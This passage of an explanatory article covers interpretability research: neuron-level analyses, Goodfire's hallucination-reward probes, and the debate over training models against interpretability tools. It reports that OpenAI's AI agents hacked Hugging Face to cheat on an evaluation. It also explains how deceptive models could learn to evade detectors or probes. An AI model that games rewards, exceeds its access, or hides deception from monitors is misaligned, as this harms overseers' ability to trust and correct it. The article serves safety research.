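McGrath was a co-author of the technical follow-up, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A neuron in such a model computes:

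activation = SiLU(gate) × up

The gate and up values are two different weighted sums of the layer's input. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. A strongly positive gate value therefore switches the neuron on, and the sign of the up value determines whether the activation is positive or negative. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the model's running total. A negative activation pushes the total in the opposite direction from a positive one, so it can make sense to study positive and negative activations separately.

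Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so most of these activations contributed little. By Bushnaq's reasoning, even a small rise in error can represent a lot of training, but 2.9% is still a modest rise after removing so many activations.

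They then traced what made each neuron fire and how later neurons used its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect, although some were polysemantic. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used the descriptions to predict when neurons would fire. Its predictions were right 95% of the time, but the comparison was with random text, and a passage about Colorado is much easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah.

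In a more demanding test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage they judged repairable. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do with a wrong description.

Researchers elsewhere had reached a similar conclusion months before Cammarata's essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. They used this to trace circuits directly through neurons.

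In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but in both cases it raises the probability of the word "John".

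The 1% and Cammarata's 90% therefore measure different things. A neuron could represent unrelated concepts at different times but never contribute two of them at once. Shone and Dunlap also confirmed an old worry about neurons, since making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. But these neurons generally represented related concepts, so researchers could still read how the model recalled the fact.

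### How much do readable neurons explain?

Goodfire's pruning result came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have far more neurons, and the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models (those without a mixture-of-experts design), though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

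Goodfire's figure of 7.8% didn't count one expert, which is active for every token and which Goodfire had left untouched. In the same test, inneratom-ai included that expert and found that the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered the share needed to 12%. That is still sparse, but explaining a large model's next word may mean accounting for hundreds of thousands of active neurons, however clear each one is.

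The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked whether the descriptions would hold for gibberish, attempts to bypass safety training, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. The question is reasonable because safety researchers most need to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations.

Some prominent researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay when it came out. According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall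 outlook for interpretability much.

The November studies partly answer Potts, since they quantify an argument that had been informal. They do much less to answer Hilton, because you could know what every neuron responds to and still not know how a model plans or why it deceives someone. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Tigges and colleagues say their approach could fail if the meaningful units turn out to be groups of neurons or shapes in activation space. McGrath's helix is a good example of why they might. A neuron that fires for numbers near five would be easy to label correctly, but the label would cover only a patch of the curve, like the SAE feature he had criticised. The results from Tigges and colleagues suggest that neurons are usable units, but don't rule out larger structures built from them. McGrath's two positions are therefore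 compatible, but easier access to neurons doesn't by itself give him the general account of addition he wanted.

Neurons do have the practical advantage of needing no extra training or labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested them on safety tasks in open models. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models.

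## Using interpretability to steer training, and the dispute over it, 2026

Until 2026, Goodfire had mostly used interpretability to study models that had finished training. In February, McGrath proposed using it during training, to see what a model was about to learn from each example and choose what it should learn. He called this intentional design and argued for it in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*.

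McGrath complained that developers can't see where training is going. They choose data and a reward, train the model, test it, adjust something and start again. Each round is expensive, and the tests may miss problems that nobody thought to look for. A model also learns much more from a training text than its author intended, such as which ideas tend to appear together. His example was emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

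### Arithmetic in pirate speech

To show how developers might choose what a model learns, McGrath gave the example of a text in which a model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would improve the model's arithmetic but also teach it to talk like a pirate all the time. A developer who wants only the arithmetic has to separate the two lessons first.

Goodfire did this with an SAE, giving each feature a score:

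score of feature i = average over all tokens t of aᵢ(t) × (dᵢ · g(t))

Here aᵢ(t) is how active the feature is at token t, and dᵢ is its direction. The gradient g(t) is the small change to the activations at that token that would most increase the model's error. The essay doesn't give a sign convention, but one follows from this definition. A negative score means more of the feature would lower the error, so training tends to strengthen the feature, while a positive score means training tends to weaken it.

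Suppose a text has two tokens, the network has two activations, the arithmetic feature is (1, 0) and the pirate feature is (0, 1). With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Gradient | Arithmetic: activity × inner product | Pirate: activity × inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Arr" | (0.1, −0.4) | 0 × 0.1 = 0 | 3 × −0.4 = −1.2 |
| "twelve" | (−0.6, −0.2) | 2 × −0.6 = −1.2 | 1 × −0.2 = −0.2 |
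| Average | | −0.6 | −0.7 |

Both scores are negative, so training on this text would strengthen both features, and pirate speech slightly more.

McGrath's real example had many more features, including one for encouraging language and one for transitional phrases that begin with "So". Because the features are labeled in words, a developer could ask in plain English to leave out the pirate part. McGrath described the longer-term version of the plan as "giving gradient descent a choice." In that version, a language model with a written constitution would review every training example and decide what the model should learn from it.

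The score is only a rough guide to what training will do. It is zero for any feature that is inactive throughout the text, even one that training is about to activate. It also describes changes to activations, whereas training changes weights. McGrath called the method "somewhat hacky" and thought the field would need much better ways to interpret gradients. Features can also change their meaning during training, so their labels may go out of date.

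### Why deleting part of the gradient fails

The obvious next step is to remove the pirate part of the gradient and train on the rest. If d is the pirate direction, with length 1, the calculation is:

new g = g − (g · d) × d

In the example, the gradient at "Arr" goes from (0.1, −0.4) to (0.1, 0), so it no longer pushes the model along the pirate direction. But the training texts are still in pirate speech, so the model still makes fewer errors if it learns to expect pirate words. A real network has thousands of activations at each layer, and training will eventually find another combination of them that predicts those words. The SAE could then show no growth in the pirate feature even though the model talked like a pirate.

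McGrath calls this fighting backprop. Backpropagation calculates gradients by working backwards from the error, and a method fights it by stopping the model from learning something that would still reduce the error on the training data. He would rather change the training so that learning the unwanted thing no longer reduces the error.

In preventative steering, one of the methods McGrath lists as an inspiration, researchers add the pirate direction to the model's activations during training. The model then talks like a pirate without having to learn to, so most of what is left to learn is arithmetic. After training, the researchers stop adding the direction. The method depends on how well the direction captures pirate speech, because the model will still learn whatever the direction misses.

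McGrath wrote that some algorithms can keep the arithmetic and drop the pirate speech, but the essay doesn't describe one or give a result for this example. He also admitted that the toy problem has easier solutions, such as generating arithmetic texts without pirate speech. He saw the advantage of intentional design as being able to work on each example during training, with no extra data.

He also thought intentional design would give interpretability researchers a better way to measure progress. In 2024 he had welcomed the scores that researchers used to compare SAEs. Now he found most proposed benchmarks unconvincing and suggested testing whether a tool could make training produce the desired result. This test is more demanding, but a tool could pass it while making the model harder to inspect.

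### Rewarding a model for fewer hallucinations

Goodfire's first large demonstration, *Features as Rewards* (2026), used probes to supply the reward for reinforcement learning, rather than separating gradients into features. The aim was to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up and present as fact.

Looking up every claim in every training answer would be slow and expensive, so the researchers used a language model with web access to label examples, then trained probes to predict those labels from activations. When a probe flags a claim, the model can retract it by identifying the mistake and admitting uncertainty, or correct it by also giving the right fact. One probe supplies the reward for retractions and another supplies the reward for corrections. The researchers expected retractions to be easier to learn because the model doesn't need to have the right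 answer to make one.

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes text written by the model in training. The model in training therefore can't increase its reward just by rearranging its own activations, and has to change what it writes. It could still learn to write falsehoods that the frozen copy represents as true, so the arrangement makes gaming the reward harder but not impossible.

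The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. That figure used best-of-32 sampling, which means generating 32 options and keeping the one with the highest score. *Features as Rewards* splits the reduction into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model hallucinated less in the first place | 10 |
| Corrections stayed in the answer while the model continued writing | 35 |
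| Corrections and retractions resolved the flagged claims | 13 |

The largest part of the reduction comes from leaving the model's corrections in the answer as it writes, which seems to make it more careful later in the answer. Only about a sixth comes from the trained model making fewer initial mistakes. When the corrections were kept out of the answer, the reduction was 31%. The original model achieved about the same reduction with monitoring and corrections but no reinforcement learning, so a developer could get roughly half the benefit without changing the model.

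The experiment is therefore better evidence for probes as monitors than for intentional design, but it also bears directly on the risks. McGrath reported that the method held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. The probe could also still detect hallucinations from the trained model's activations, although the researchers had fitted it to the original model. This surprised McGrath, since one would expect training against a probe to make it useless.

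Goodfire has also used interpretability to change the training data. In September 2026, the research institute Ai2, which publishes the data and code behind its language models, described a project in which Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples in preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. Goodfire then tested targeted fixes that kept the broader improvements. Changing the examples is a simple way to avoid working against backpropagation, because training no longer rewards the unwanted behaviour.

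### The argument over the test set

Machine-learning researchers usually keep some data out of training so they can test the finished model on examples it hasn't seen. Many AI safety researchers want to reserve interpretability for testing in the same way. If a model learns to behave well only when someone might be watching, examining its internals could still reveal the problem. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discussed this idea in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Training a model on what interpretability tools find could ruin them as an independent check.

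Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of the models a laboratory might produce are deceptive, and a detector flags 90% of those but only 5% of the honest ones. About 10% of the models that pass would then be deceptive. Now suppose the laboratory trains its models to pass, and the deceptive ones learn to pass as often as the honest ones. Half of the models that pass would then be deceptive, even though the detector flags fewer models than before.

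But training could also make nine in ten of the deceptive models honest, while the rest learn to evade the detector. Then 5% of the models that pass would be deceptive, a better result than leaving the detector out of training. The detector would give the same readings in both cases, so the laboratory would need another test to know which had happened.

The LessWrong discussion *Goodfire and training on interpretability* was about whether Goodfire was using "the Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against an interpretability tool until the tool stops working. One commenter thought that choosing which parts of a gradient to use might be different from punishing bad thoughts. Another replied that this would help only if researchers could correctly interpret every part, because the training pressure would otherwise move into the parts they didn't understand. This objection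 is strong for the pirate example, where the data keep rewarding pirate speech in any form.

A third commenter pointed to human compassion. People can feel distress just because they believe a faraway friend is suffering, which suggests that the brain's reward system responds to something in its own model of the world. Compassion doesn't usually disappear with age, so a reward based on internal states can apparently last. The commenter saw this as a reason to develop a theory of when such rewards work, a project they thought was probably quite different from Goodfire's.

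McGrath agreed that there was "a real tension" and proposed using different tools for training and testing. Training tools run constantly, so they have to use little compute, and SAEs would suit that job. A laboratory tests a finished model far less often, so it could use slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate it at length, or activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations.

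This works only if the two sets of tools have different blind spots. If a model learns to store a concept in a form that an SAE can't read, an activation oracle may or may not be able to. McGrath acknowledged that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent they can be. He was more hopeful about oracles and agents because they can recognise a wider range of patterns. He called all the proposed solutions hypothetical and said they would need extensive testing first.

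He was more explicit in the LessWrong thread *themanxloiner's shortform*, where he said he would endorse such techniques in frontier training only with "a strong solution to the train/test issue". On The Cognitive Revolution in March 2026, Labenz summarised McGrath and Balsam's position: the techniques were immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

Neel Nanda of DeepMind also defended the research without calling for its use in frontier models. Developers already train on a model's behaviour, which is an imperfect measure of what they want, and Nanda thought only experiments could show whether training on its internals was worse. He doubted that interpretability was yet reliable enough to be the final test.

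Nanda's most useful argument is that an intervention can work when the data support two lessons, because it only has to make the bad one harder to learn than the good one. A model trained on insecure code, for instance, could learn to write insecure code or to be malicious in general. Blocking the second lesson leaves the first, which fits the data just as well. Deletion fails with the pirate texts because they offer no such alternative. Nanda was more worried about repeatedly retraining a probe during training, since that could push the model towards representations that no probe can read.

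Critics replied that training on behaviour leaves the internals as a further check, whereas training on internals may leave none. They also worried that laboratories would use any technique that improved a product unless somebody had already shown that it hid problems. Nanda answered that interpretability consists of many tools, some of which might still work when others failed, and that outside researchers could run the necessary experiments even if Goodfire didn't. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, has found that training with lie detectors can make models either more honest or better at evading the detector, depending on the details.

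The hallucination probe's survival supports McGrath's position, but the model in that case had an easy honest option, which was to say that it wasn't sure. A model pursuing a hidden goal might have no equally easy way to earn the reward without giving up the goal, so the result may not apply to the cases that worry the critics most.

### Investors and OpenAI

Goodfire announced its plans for intentional design along with the $150 million funding round, which valued the company at $1.25 billion. According to Longterm Wiki, B Capital led the round, and the other investors included Salesforce Ventures and former Google head Eric Schmidt. Some critics assumed that investors expected Goodfire to sell its training methods to the largest AI companies.

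McGrath thought this was "highly unlikely". He argued in *themanxloiner's shortform* that a leading laboratory would want exclusive rights, so a single deal would have to be enormous to be worthwhile, and the laboratory would then have a strong incentive to do the work itself. He also thought Goodfire would find it hard to sell a training method without revealing how it worked. Nanda suggested that training on interpretability was only one of several directions and not crucial to Goodfire's profits, and McGrath confirmed this. A critic who had heard otherwise from people familiar with the company was not convinced.

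But McGrath wouldn't promise to turn leading laboratories away. He wanted to be free to sell them monitoring tools, which he considered almost certainly benign, and perhaps milder training methods such as hallucination reduction. He also said a really good alignment technique would be worthless unless someone used it when it mattered. He did commit Goodfire to not working on self-improving superintelligence. The critic asked how the company could keep that commitment while serving laboratories openly pursuing such systems, and said a partnership might lead to an acquisition.

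The critic also said Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret. McGrath accepted this as a fair reason for distrust and said the company's standard paperwork no longer included them. Commercial secrecy is a related problem, since outsiders can't check whether a training method damages interpretability tools unless Goodfire publishes enough detail. The essay promised substantial publication but left out the algorithms that supposedly solve the pirate problem.

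In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), with McGrath among its senior authors, used this incident to introduce probes for reward hacking, which means earning a reward by cheating. The probes can detect such cheating in real time from a signal inside the model. A developer could also use a probe sold for monitoring as a training reward.

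OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were investigating these security breaches. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* describes Goodfire as backed by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. The acquisition price would have been more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. The Information reported separately that Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable another way, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

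The two companies agreed on a partnership instead. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that researchers from Goodfire and three other organisations would work inside the company. Goodfire's team will use Goodfire's platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that the main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". OpenAI's researchers will use the findings to make safety improvements, and Goodfire will publish what it learns as the work progresses.

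This description covers reading a model's internals during training. It doesn't mention using them as a reward or changing gradients, although "alignment" could include both. Even monitoring can select for models that pass a probe if researchers keep adjusting the training until the probe stops flagging problems, though this happens more slowly than with reinforcement learning.

The agreement also differs from an outside audit. Apollo Research, another of the four organisations, will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work, though he welcomed the extra help. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme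 as a whole appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised outside researchers.
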